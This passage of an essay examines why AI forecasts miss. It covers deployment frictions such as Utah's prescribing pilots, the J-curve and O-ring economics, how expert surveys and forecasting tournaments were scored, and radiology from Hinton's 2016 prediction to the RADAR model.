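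Waivers can also meet resistance. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board, which has only an advisory role, asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. State officials declined, saying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still reviewed every renewal. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the acne app is a medical device that needs federal review, which no state can waive. Better AI would give regulators better evidence, but it wouldn't settle which of them has the authority to decide.

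Liability takes even longer to settle. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for its consequences. The health law scholar Michelle Mello, in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), says courts have not worked out whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, mostly because the question hasn't come before them. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, the first of its kind. In Legion's case, the state suspended some licensing enforcement but did not change patients' right to sue. Insurers need past claims to set premiums, and courts can't set precedents until someone sues. Safer AI should eventually make insurance cheaper, but it might also delay the precedents, since fewer patients would be injured and sue.

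Payment depends on who benefits and who holds the budget. Nolla charges patients directly, from $4.99 a month, so it needs no agreement with an insurer. An American company that sells to hospitals often has to persuade insurers to pay for its tool, or show the hospital that the tool saves more than it costs. A clinic that earns a fee for each visit loses income when software makes the visit unnecessary, however accurate or cheap the software is.

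### Integration into daily work

Integration is slow partly because, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, organisations never write down much of what their staff know. Each organisation has to find out for itself where a tool fits. Better AI can shorten this stage suddenly. For example, an office might pay invoices in four steps: read the invoice, match it to an order, resolve any discrepancy, and send the money. If software can do everything except resolve discrepancies, a person has to take over in the middle, check what has happened so far, and hand the work back. Once the software can resolve discrepancies too, it can do all four steps without interruption, and the person checks only the result.

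*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds an economic model around such chains of adjacent automated steps. In the model, steady improvement in AI can produce uneven productivity gains, because the benefit of automating one step depends on whether AI also does the steps beside it. Years of little change in the invoice office would therefore be weak evidence that the next year will bring little change.

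### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

The usual precedent for slow complementary investment is the electric motor. The economist Paul David told its history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Owners put machines where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors. Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor, kept the shafts, and gained little.

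Larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, and stop one without stopping the others. But this required new buildings and different ways of hiring and training, and few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still worked. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not reach half until around 1920. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the gains did not appear in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station.

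The length of this stage depended on how long old buildings lasted and how many experiments it took to find a better layout, so a better motor would not have shortened it. AI may be different because it can help with the redesign itself, for instance by writing the software that connects a firm's old databases. A system that can read the same screens and use the same programs as a clerk may also fit into an office that nobody has redesigned. Where this is true, forecasts based on the history of the motor would predict deployment too late.

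A successful investment can lower measured productivity at first. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains why. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a day. The firm assigns ten of them to redesign its work around a new technology, and output falls to 90. Official figures show a 10% fall in productivity because they include the units but not the new procedures that the ten are developing. Later all 100 return to production and make 120 units a day. Measured productivity then rises by a third, although it is 20% above its starting point. On a graph, it dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

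The three economists estimated the hidden investment that accompanied computers from the stock market value of firms that used them. When they counted this investment, their estimate of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. Their argument explains why an early dip in measured productivity need not mean that a technology has failed, but it doesn't help a forecaster recognise one that has, because the early figures look the same in both cases.

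### The tasks that remain

In 1986 the failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the seal, in which one badly done task can ruin the whole product. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs* applies the theory to occupations, with examples such as a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

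An insurance adjuster might do four tasks on each claim: collecting documents, inspecting the damage, estimating the cost and negotiating with the customer. A claim is worth $1,000 to the firm if all four go right and nothing otherwise. The adjuster spends two hours on each task and gets each one right 80% of the time, so a claim is worth 1,000 × 0.8⁴ = $410 on average. Software then takes over the documents and the estimate, and does them only as well as the adjuster did. With four hours for each remaining task, the adjuster now gets each right 90% of the time, and the average value rises to 1,000 × 0.8² × 0.9² = $518.

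If the software improves to 99%, the value rises again, to $794. One extra percentage point of accuracy in negotiation was worth $5.12 before the software arrived and is now worth $8.82. Automating half of the job has made skill in the other half more valuable. How much of that value the adjuster receives as pay depends on how many other people can negotiate equally well.

Adoption can be abrupt in this example. Software that got its two tasks right 70% of the time would bring the value to $397, less than the adjuster achieves alone, so the firm would not use it. At 72% the value would be $420, and the firm would automate both tasks at once if the software were cheap enough. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, show in a general model that workers' income can rise when firms automate part of a job, and that firms may have to automate several tasks together even though the machines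 improve smoothly. They conclude that indices of exposure to AI, such as the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, overstate job losses when they add up tasks that depend on one another.

The O-ring argument gives a reason to expect a delay before software replaces the adjuster, and possibly higher pay for the adjuster in the meantime, but the delay lasts only until AI can do the hardest task. If software reached 99% on all four tasks, the average claim would be worth $961 without an adjuster.

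### What cheaper output does to demand

Translators who handle twice as many words keep their jobs if orders double. That is more likely if the price also halves, but the price usually falls by less because wages are only part of it. Suppose a building survey costs $100, of which $60 pays surveyors and $40 covers everything else. If AI halves the surveyors' time, the price falls to $70 and each survey needs half as much labour. Economists measure how customers respond by the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With a constant elasticity e, sales grow by a factor of (100/70)ᵉ. The table starts from 100 surveys and 100 surveyors.

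| Elasticity of demand | Surveys sold | Surveyors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 60 |
| 1 | 143 | 71 |
| 2 | 204 | 102 |
| 3 | 292 | 146 |

Employment is maintained only if the price elasticity of demand is above about 1.9, whereas an elasticity of 1 would be enough if the price fell by the same proportion as the labour needed per unit. For many services the elasticity is probably below 1.9, at least in the first years, before customers have found new uses for the cheaper product.

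Demand can grow faster than automation reduces the need for labour, sometimes for a very long time. The economist James Bessen has shown that in the United States, machines took over 98% of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of weavers grew because people bought so much more cloth. In the 20th century, when most people already had plenty, further automation reduced employment. Commentators often cite continued demand for radiologists as a present-day parallel. Better AI makes demand grow faster by lowering prices further, but each price cut adds less demand once customers have nearly all they want.

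### When friction explains too much

When AI's effects arrive late, friction is easy to blame, because some approval, contract or training programme is nearly always unfinished. That explanation can be wrong, as it is for Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tool to explain why AI spreads slowly where errors are dangerous. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, which is of little use for a warning that is supposed to come earlier. Hospitals had already installed the tool, so it failed because it couldn't do the task, not because of approval or integration. Such failures make other hospitals cautious, and that caution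 is a reasonable form of friction.

The same distinction applies to systems that do a task well on average but unpredictably. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that researchers including Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. This lag is a shortfall in capability, so a forecaster who treats it as a deployment problem will wrongly conclude that the technology arrived on time.

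Products that spread quickly pose a different problem for the view. By August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that most people used AI only occasionally, with total use between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity, 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, is a quarter of that share. The gain was therefore small mainly because people used the tools so little, and it could grow quickly if they used them more. The figures are also more than two years old. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a few occupations, such as copywriters and translators, had already lost a substantial number of jobs.

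A defender of this view can say that general chatbots spread quickly because they skipped most stages of deployment, needing no medical approval, insurer or new building. That is a good answer if the defender counted the stages before seeing how fast chatbots spread. The question remains what happens when a general model becomes good enough to do work that previously required a specialised product, which had to be bought and installed separately.

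*AI Is Not Normal Technology* grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't show AI to be like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor call their position a worldview. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say worldviews can contradict each other and still seem tautological to those who hold them, and they find it strange that one disappointing product, OpenAI's GPT-5, won people over to theirs. By the same reasoning, one impressive product should not drive people away, which makes the position hard to test over a year or two. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their reply to Thompson, they apply the argument about slow diffusion to jobs but not to misuse, since an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to reorganise.

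A forecaster can make the claim testable by naming the barrier and estimating its length in advance. If use does not rise after officials or customers remove that barrier, the forecaster has misidentified the cause. Utah will provide a small test. If the acne app passes all three stages and physicians keep agreeing with it, but few patients use it, then something other than the law kept AI from prescribing. Likewise, if a system spreads no faster in a lightly regulated country than in a strictly regulated one, regulation explains little of the delay.

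Evidence about the stages would count most against Narayanan and Kapoor. They forecast that AI's impact will take decades because they assume that organisations change at their own pace, whatever AI can do. That assumption would be wrong if firms that took two years to build one generation of models into their work took two months with the next, with the same staff and rules. Forecasts of impact would then have to follow forecasts of capability much more closely.

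## The view that most forecasts were reasonable

Some researchers doubt that forecasts of AI were as wrong as commentators assume. They argue that the forecasts people remember are a biased sample, because bold predictions attract attention and are remembered when they turn out wrong, while the cautious guesses of ordinary experts go unrecorded. They also argue that forecasts have a respectable record where someone asked many experts the same question and checked their answers years later.

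### How a quotation becomes famous

Selection can badly distort a record of forecasts. Suppose 100 researchers each name a year for some event, their answers form a bell curve centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of eight years, and the event happens in 2030. As a group they are exactly right. But the earliest of 100 such answers falls, on average, 2.5 standard deviations before the middle. A journalist who quotes the boldest researcher will therefore print a date of about 2010, and readers who see only that quotation will think researchers were wrong by 20 years.

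Some of the best-known predictions from the early history of AI have been distorted. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts* (Muehlhauser 2016) traces them to their sources. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". He meant that this would be technically possible, since in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

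A 1972 poll recorded the views of less widely quoted researchers. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports when respondents expected adult human-level AI: 17 said within 20 years, 20 said 50 years, and 26 said more than 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer of 50 years was longer than in almost all later surveys. The 63 answers also far outnumber the 11 other predictions from before 1980 in the collection Grace used, most of which were public statements.

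Selection does not explain everything, though. Muehlhauser also found real over-optimism between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. The poll was not accurate either, since 37 of the 63 respondents expected human-level AI by 2022. The selection argument shows that famous forecasts are worse than typical ones, but only scored forecasts can show whether typical ones are accurate.

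### Scoring the 2016 survey

The largest early set of forecasts comes from the 2016 survey, for which Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 replies. Besides broad questions about all tasks and all jobs, the survey had questions about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Each respondent saw four of these questions, chosen at random, so 24 to 52 people answered each one.

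Levermore scored the answers in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because "feasible" meant that a top lab could do the task within a year, Levermore allowed one year for building and checked how likely the experts had thought each task was to be feasible within five and a half years. Respondents had estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and Levermore rounded down to the nearest of these probabilities. For writing simple programs in Python, the median answers were 3, 10 and 20 years, so the forecast counted as 10%. Levermore rounded chances below 10% up to 10%.

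By Levermore's estimate, the experts expected AI to have achieved about 9 of the 32 tasks, and it had achieved 10. Many of the verdicts were debatable, so Levermore's 90% confidence interval for the number achieved ran from 7 to 15. Levermore also tested whether other forecasts would have scored better, by lengthening or shortening the predicted times for every task or by shuffling the forecasts between tasks.

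Two versions of the post are online with different results. The table shows both.

| Forecasts scored | Brier score, AI Impacts website | Brier score, AI Impacts blog |
|---|---|---|
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Every task takes 1.2 times as long | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Every task takes 1.5 times as long | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Every task arrives 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Every task arrives 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.26 |
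| Forecasts shuffled between tasks | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The website's figure of 0.21 is the better one to use because anyone can reproduce it from the task table there. The squared errors add up to 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives 0.2125.

Levermore concluded that the experts had the overall pace about right, since moving all the dates in either direction made the score worse. This is decent evidence that the forecasts were reasonable. Levermore also took the shuffled score as a slight sign that the experts knew which areas would move fastest, but this evidence is much weaker. The shuffled score of 0.31 came from a single random shuffle, which did worse than the average of 0.27 over all possible shuffles. About one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the experts did.

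A forecaster who knew only that machines would manage about nine of the 32 tasks, and so gave each a 29% chance, would have scored 0.215. The experts did hardly better, at 0.2125. Rounding does not explain this, since drawing a straight line between each task's stated points gives the experts 0.216. They predicted roughly how many tasks machines would manage by 2023, but showed almost no ability to predict which ones.

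However, their errors were far from random. Machines had managed six of the tasks that counted as 10% forecasts, and at 0.81 points each, these account for 4.86 of the 6.80 points. The six were writing simple Python programs, answering open-ended factual questions, answering questions with no definite answer, explaining a machine's moves in a game, transcribing noisy speech, and showing a filmed scene from a new angle. Machines had also managed three of the seven tasks that counted as 50% forecasts: grouping unfamiliar images, sorting long lists, and looking up facts. The other four were beating the best players of the strategy game StarCraft 2, beating the best Angry Birds players, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry.

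These errors explain Levermore's finding that text and code advanced faster than forecast while games and robotics advanced more slowly. Transfer from general-purpose models would explain the faster progress in text and code. No lab needed a programme on questions without definite answers, because language models trained on broad text could answer them. Deployment friction can't explain either result, since the survey asked only about feasibility.

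The verdicts on which tasks had been achieved are a weak point. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers again in 2019 and reported on both rounds in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*. They count the task of outperforming professional testers on all Atari games as achieved in March 2020 by DeepMind's program Agent57, but Levermore counted it as unmet in 2023. If Levermore had counted it as achieved, the score would have risen from 0.21 to 0.24, a larger change than the gap between the two versions of the post.

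However, Zhang and colleagues also estimated that the 2016 respondents expected about four tasks to be done by January 2022. Two were, although so small a difference could easily be chance. They also show that even specialists can have little warning of a milestone. The 2019 respondents forecast the Atari milestone for 2024, but DeepMind announced it five or six months after they answered.

### What the wording did to the answers

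Levermore scored only half of the 2016 answers. The other respondents had answered a different question, about the chance that each task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two wordings produced different forecasts, although logically the answers to both should be points on the same curve.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked some respondents when AI would have an even chance of being able to do a task, and others how likely this was within a given time. For a machine-made song good enough for the American Top 40, the first group gave a median of ten years, but the second gave only a 27.5% chance within ten years. Across all 32 tasks, the first group's median answers put 28 within ten years, while the second group's gave only 16 at least an even chance in that time. Grace and colleagues averaged the two sets of answers and reported 20 tasks.

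The effect of wording varies by task. Levermore compared ten tasks and found that asking for probabilities gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two. On broad questions, though, the effect is large and has lasted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2023 round, respondents who named a year put an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away. The researchers do not know which wording is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

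The experts' forecast therefore depends on which group of respondents one reads. The median probabilities from the second wording add up to about 13 tasks expected by the middle of 2026, while the first wording implies at least 18. If the actual count were 15, the first group would have been too bold and the second too cautious, even though both came from the same population and answered in the same weeks.

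### The same tasks ten years on

The ten-year mark passed in the summer of 2026, so the table can cover six of the tasks that Levermore had to judge early.

| Task | Median wait, first wording | Chance within ten years, second wording | Levermore's verdict, 2023 | Author's own judgement, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple programs in Python | 10 years | 50% | Met | Met, years early |
| All Atari games | 10 years | 50% | Not met | Met in 2020 |
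| Folding laundry like a shop worker | 5.5 years | 55% | Not met | Close, but speed not shown |
| Beating the best StarCraft 2 players | 5 years | 70% | Not met | Not shown, probably feasible |
| Matching the best Putnam entrants | 35 years | 5% | Not met | Feasible, decades early |
| Publishable theorems | 50 years | 5% | Not met | Feasible for proofs, choice of theorem in doubt |

The Python forecast is the easiest to judge. The survey asked for code as simple as a sorting routine. Epoch AI reports that by the end of 2025 the best system resolved 80.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs and feature requests from public Python projects.

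Laundry is harder to judge because the task has two parts, folding as well as the median clothing-store employee and folding as fast. Robots now do the first part in ordinary homes. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that the American company Sunday placed its robot Memo in 20 unfamiliar households. Over several weeks, Memo folded 1,860 garments in 121 sessions, and people controlled it remotely for only 0.2% of the working time. These are the company's figures, and they do not include folding speed. Other coverage suggests that the skill is new. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks robots have yet faced, and *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026) still calls laundry the real test. The experts' median date for this task was the end of 2021, so they were at least about five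 years too early.

The StarCraft milestone, like the Angry Birds one, may be unmet mainly because labs had other priorities. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019, but it did not reliably beat the very best players, and it read structured data from the game instead of watching the screen as the survey required. Labs then largely moved on. The closest recent evidence comes from an older game and tests a different skill. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), general-purpose models get an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War. Programs by the best model, GPT-6 Astra, win 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written programs. A lab that spent a year on StarCraft 2 would probably meet the milestone, but no lab has demonstrated this.

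In mathematics the experts were wrong by decades, in the other direction. The combined 2016 forecast was that machines would match the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, around 2050. In July 2026 several AI systems earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). The Putnam assumes more advanced mathematics, but models had also solved 40.7% of FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and about three quarters of that benchmark's problems are at graduate or research level. Systems that can do both could almost certainly be made to match the best Putnam entrants within a year.

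The combined forecast for publishable theorems was about 2059 in the 2016 survey, and in the 2023 round it was still 22 years away. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers confirmed. In January, Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI progress, had given a 20% chance that AI would write a paper fit for a top journal by the end of the year. In August it judged that AI had already done so in spirit. Several people objected that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write such a paper. That objection does not apply to the 2016 task, which requires theorems and proofs but does not mention exposition. However, the task also requires the system to come up with the theorems itself, and people had posed the open questions in advance.

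Adding Atari and the Putnam to Levermore's ten gives 12 tasks, or 13 with theorems, and the other 26 have not been rechecked. The total has therefore probably passed the 13 implied by the second wording, though it is unclear whether it has reached the 18 implied by the first. The survey still holds up as a forecast of the overall count, but it was a poor guide to particular fields, and its errors there have grown with time. For example, a planner who used it in 2016 to decide whether to worry first about shop workers or mathematicians would have chosen wrongly.

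Researchers quickly corrected some of these forecasts. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked about 18 of the same tasks, and the forecasts for 13 had moved earlier. The date for the Putnam was 29 years earlier, for a bestselling novel 25 years earlier, and for publishable theorems 12 years earlier. The real shift was probably larger, because the 2019 question required a lab to have publicly achieved the task, which is a stricter standard than feasibility.

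### Forecasting tournaments and benchmarks

A survey response takes a few minutes, and the respondent faces no penalty for being wrong. Forecasting platforms and tournaments reward accuracy, and some recruit people with proven records, so a defender of systematic forecasts should expect better results there.

One early forecasting trial began badly. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from the platform Hypermind of the best score an AI system would reach by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of contest math problems. The forecast was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. The earlier trend was a very poor guide because most of the gain came when Google released Minerva, a large language model with extra training on mathematical text, which raised the best score from about 7% to 50%.

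The next year's forecasts were better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecast for June 2023, giving probabilities for a range of possible scores. The actual results, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exams, fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecast, reasonably close to the middle. Forecasters on the public site Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated MMLU for a second time. Their median was 72.5%, although combining the strengths of two published models should already have given about 74%. GPT-4 set the MMLU record with five worked examples in its prompt and no special training for the exams, so the gain came entirely from general progress.

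Forecasts over longer horizons had larger errors. Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were experts in particular fields and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes in AI.

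| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because a better general-purpose model raises scores on all four tests at once. Multiplying the four probabilities, which gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, therefore makes the forecasts look worse than they were. The forecasters made something closer to one large mistake, about the pace of general progress, which affected all four forecasts. If progress comes from outside a field, errors should cluster in this way, and one tournament supplies little independent evidence about forecasters' skill, however many benchmarks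 it covers.

The superforecasters' estimates were too low partly because they lacked information. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, only slightly above the 50% that Minerva had reached that summer. Some had apparently not heard of Minerva, although they may also have run short of time. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts, but not enough.

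The same people were too optimistic about other technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median was $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. General pessimism about technology therefore cannot explain why the participants underestimated AI. Cheap hydrogen and carbon capture require companies to finance and build large plants, the kind of slow complementary investment emphasized in the deployment view, whereas a language model's benchmark score improves as soon as somebody trains a better model and runs the test.

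Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, as *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, though the median did not beat the trend rule either. The institute notes that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, both of which favour such rules. Still, on most questions the human forecasts added little to extending the trend, and on AI, where results rose above past trends, they did poorly.

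The superforecasters seem to have learned from this. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the superforecasters' median was 2028 and the experts' was 2030, the reverse of the order in 2022.

### One year of benchmarks and revenue

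The best result for systematic forecasting comes from a survey that AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran at the start of 2025. Its 421 participants predicted where five benchmarks would stand at the end of the year, and Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The last column shows how often those ranges contained it.

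| Benchmark | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to Python software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
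| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as they should have. Two forecasts were nearly perfect, and only the one for Cybench missed by as much as 20 points. Some participants explained their low Cybench forecasts by saying that labs would hesitate to publish high scores on a test of hacking. They misjudged what companies would disclose, and a forecast about technical progress alone would have been closer.

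Some of this accuracy came from errors cancelling. While the survey was open, OpenAI released results for its o3 model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% too low among people who answered before then and around 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, so the combined median was close to the actual result. A July update changed most of the tasks in OSWorld, so the forecast and the result refer to somewhat different tests.

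AI Digest's participants were also a selected sample, recruited mainly through its newsletter and the social network X. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, far sooner than researchers in the 2023 survey did. They already expected rapid progress, and they were forecasting in a year when progress was rapid. Famous pundits are a selected sample too, but AI Digest's participants were selected before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight can't have distorted the selection as it does in a list of quotations. Within the survey, participants who expected such machines by 2030 scored no better than those who expected them later.

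The 2025 survey also asked about effects outside the laboratory, which the 2016 survey had deliberately left out of its narrow tasks. That omission limits the defence of systematic forecasts, because predictions about radiologists or drivers losing their jobs are impact forecasts and cannot be judged by a good record on feasibility or benchmarks. On the few impact questions that AI Digest asked, the median participant did worse than on benchmarks. The median participant expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did.

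The largest miss was on the combined annualised revenue (recent revenue converted to a yearly rate) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of participants' 80% ranges contained the result. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many participants also assumed that revenue would grow two to three times in a year, when it grew 4.8 times. Even from the correct starting figure, their assumption would have given at most $19.2 billion.

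Of the three explanations, the deployment view fits this miss least well, because it implies that use will lag behind capability. People who were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone else forecast benchmark scores well but still forecast sales far too low. Defenders of the view can answer that revenue measures what customers pay, not what they gain. Factory owners bought electric motors long before the motors raised output, and firms may be buying AI in the same way. If so, productivity figures would eventually show it. But assuming a long lag would have put a forecast of 2025 sales even further below the actual $30.4 billion than the median forecast of $16 billion.

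## Radiology and whether matching experts changes the job

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do their work better within five years, or ten at most, and compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. The economist Joshua Gans, who attended, recalls that neither of the two other AI researchers on stage objected.

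Gans separates the prediction in this statement from the advice, and Hinton's coyote comparison adds a claim about jobs. Hinton made a capability forecast (machines would read scans better than radiologists by 2021, or 2026 at the latest), gave advice (stop training), and implied an impact forecast (the profession was about to collapse). According to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he expected radiologists to work with AI. He thus gave up the impact forecast but kept the capability forecast. That leaves the advice unsupported, because telling students to avoid a profession means predicting what jobs it will offer them.

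### One tool for each disease

When Hinton spoke, the natural way to automate radiology was to train a classifier on images that doctors had labelled for one condition. Most commercial products still worked this way years later. Gans quotes the writer Deena Mousa, who explains that one model might look for lung nodules on a chest CT and another for rib fractures. A radiologist would need dozens of models to cover even a modest part of a day's work, and would get back a list of separate answers.

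These products did not meet the five-year deadline. In 2023 *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI* compared eight commercial systems with 204 radiologists from 11 countries on chest images and mammograms. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. The radiologists scored 0.96 and missed 9% of the abnormal images, while the systems scored 0.87 and missed 29%.

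Some single-disease tools could nevertheless do things that radiologists could not. Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy, built PANDA to detect pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken without contrast dye, where doctors can rarely see it. In the records of 20,530 patients, PANDA found 31 lesions that clinicians had missed. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the institute's work, reports that each further disease took two to three years of collecting cases, labelling, training and checking. Zhang Jianpeng, one of the developers, wondered whether they would finish in a lifetime. At two years per disease, one team would need 292 years to cover 146 diseases.

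### One model for the whole abdomen

In September 2026 the same institute and a hospital in Hangzhou published *RADAR*, a model that covers 146 findings, in *Science*. They trained it on more than 400,000 abdominal CT scans and the radiologists' reports on them, so nobody had to label the images by hand. The method, called vision-language learning, comes from work on ordinary photographs. The model learns to give an image and its description similar numerical representations, and to give mismatched pairs different ones. To check a new scan for a finding, it compares the scan with two phrases, one meaning that the finding is present and the other that it is absent.

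The method worked badly when researchers applied it unchanged to the abdomen, because a lesion may appear as only a few specks among hundreds of slices, and the model relied on shortcuts instead of recognizing lesions. Zhang had watched radiologists read scans one organ at a time, so his team made the software separate the organs first and then match each one only with the sentences about it.

RADAR's average AUC was 0.913 on 39,160 examinations, about 0.895 at eight other hospitals, and 0.904 on 27,267 emergency scans, a setting the team had not trained it for. 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) reports that RADAR and 26 radiologists from 14 institutions read scans of the same 300 patients. RADAR did better on average than 23 of the radiologists, and the three who beat it were all senior. In practice doctors would also consult the patient's history and laboratory results, but a test of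 image reading is the right one for Hinton's corrected forecast.

This result combined a learning method from outside radiology with the field's own scans, reports and idea of reading by organ. A forecaster who extrapolated from the single-disease tools would have put such a model centuries away. Nearly ten years after Hinton's talk, Gans made a similar mistake, writing that AI was "far, far away" from diagnosing an image without being told what to look for. RADAR did this for the abdomen about a year later.

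### General models on hard cases

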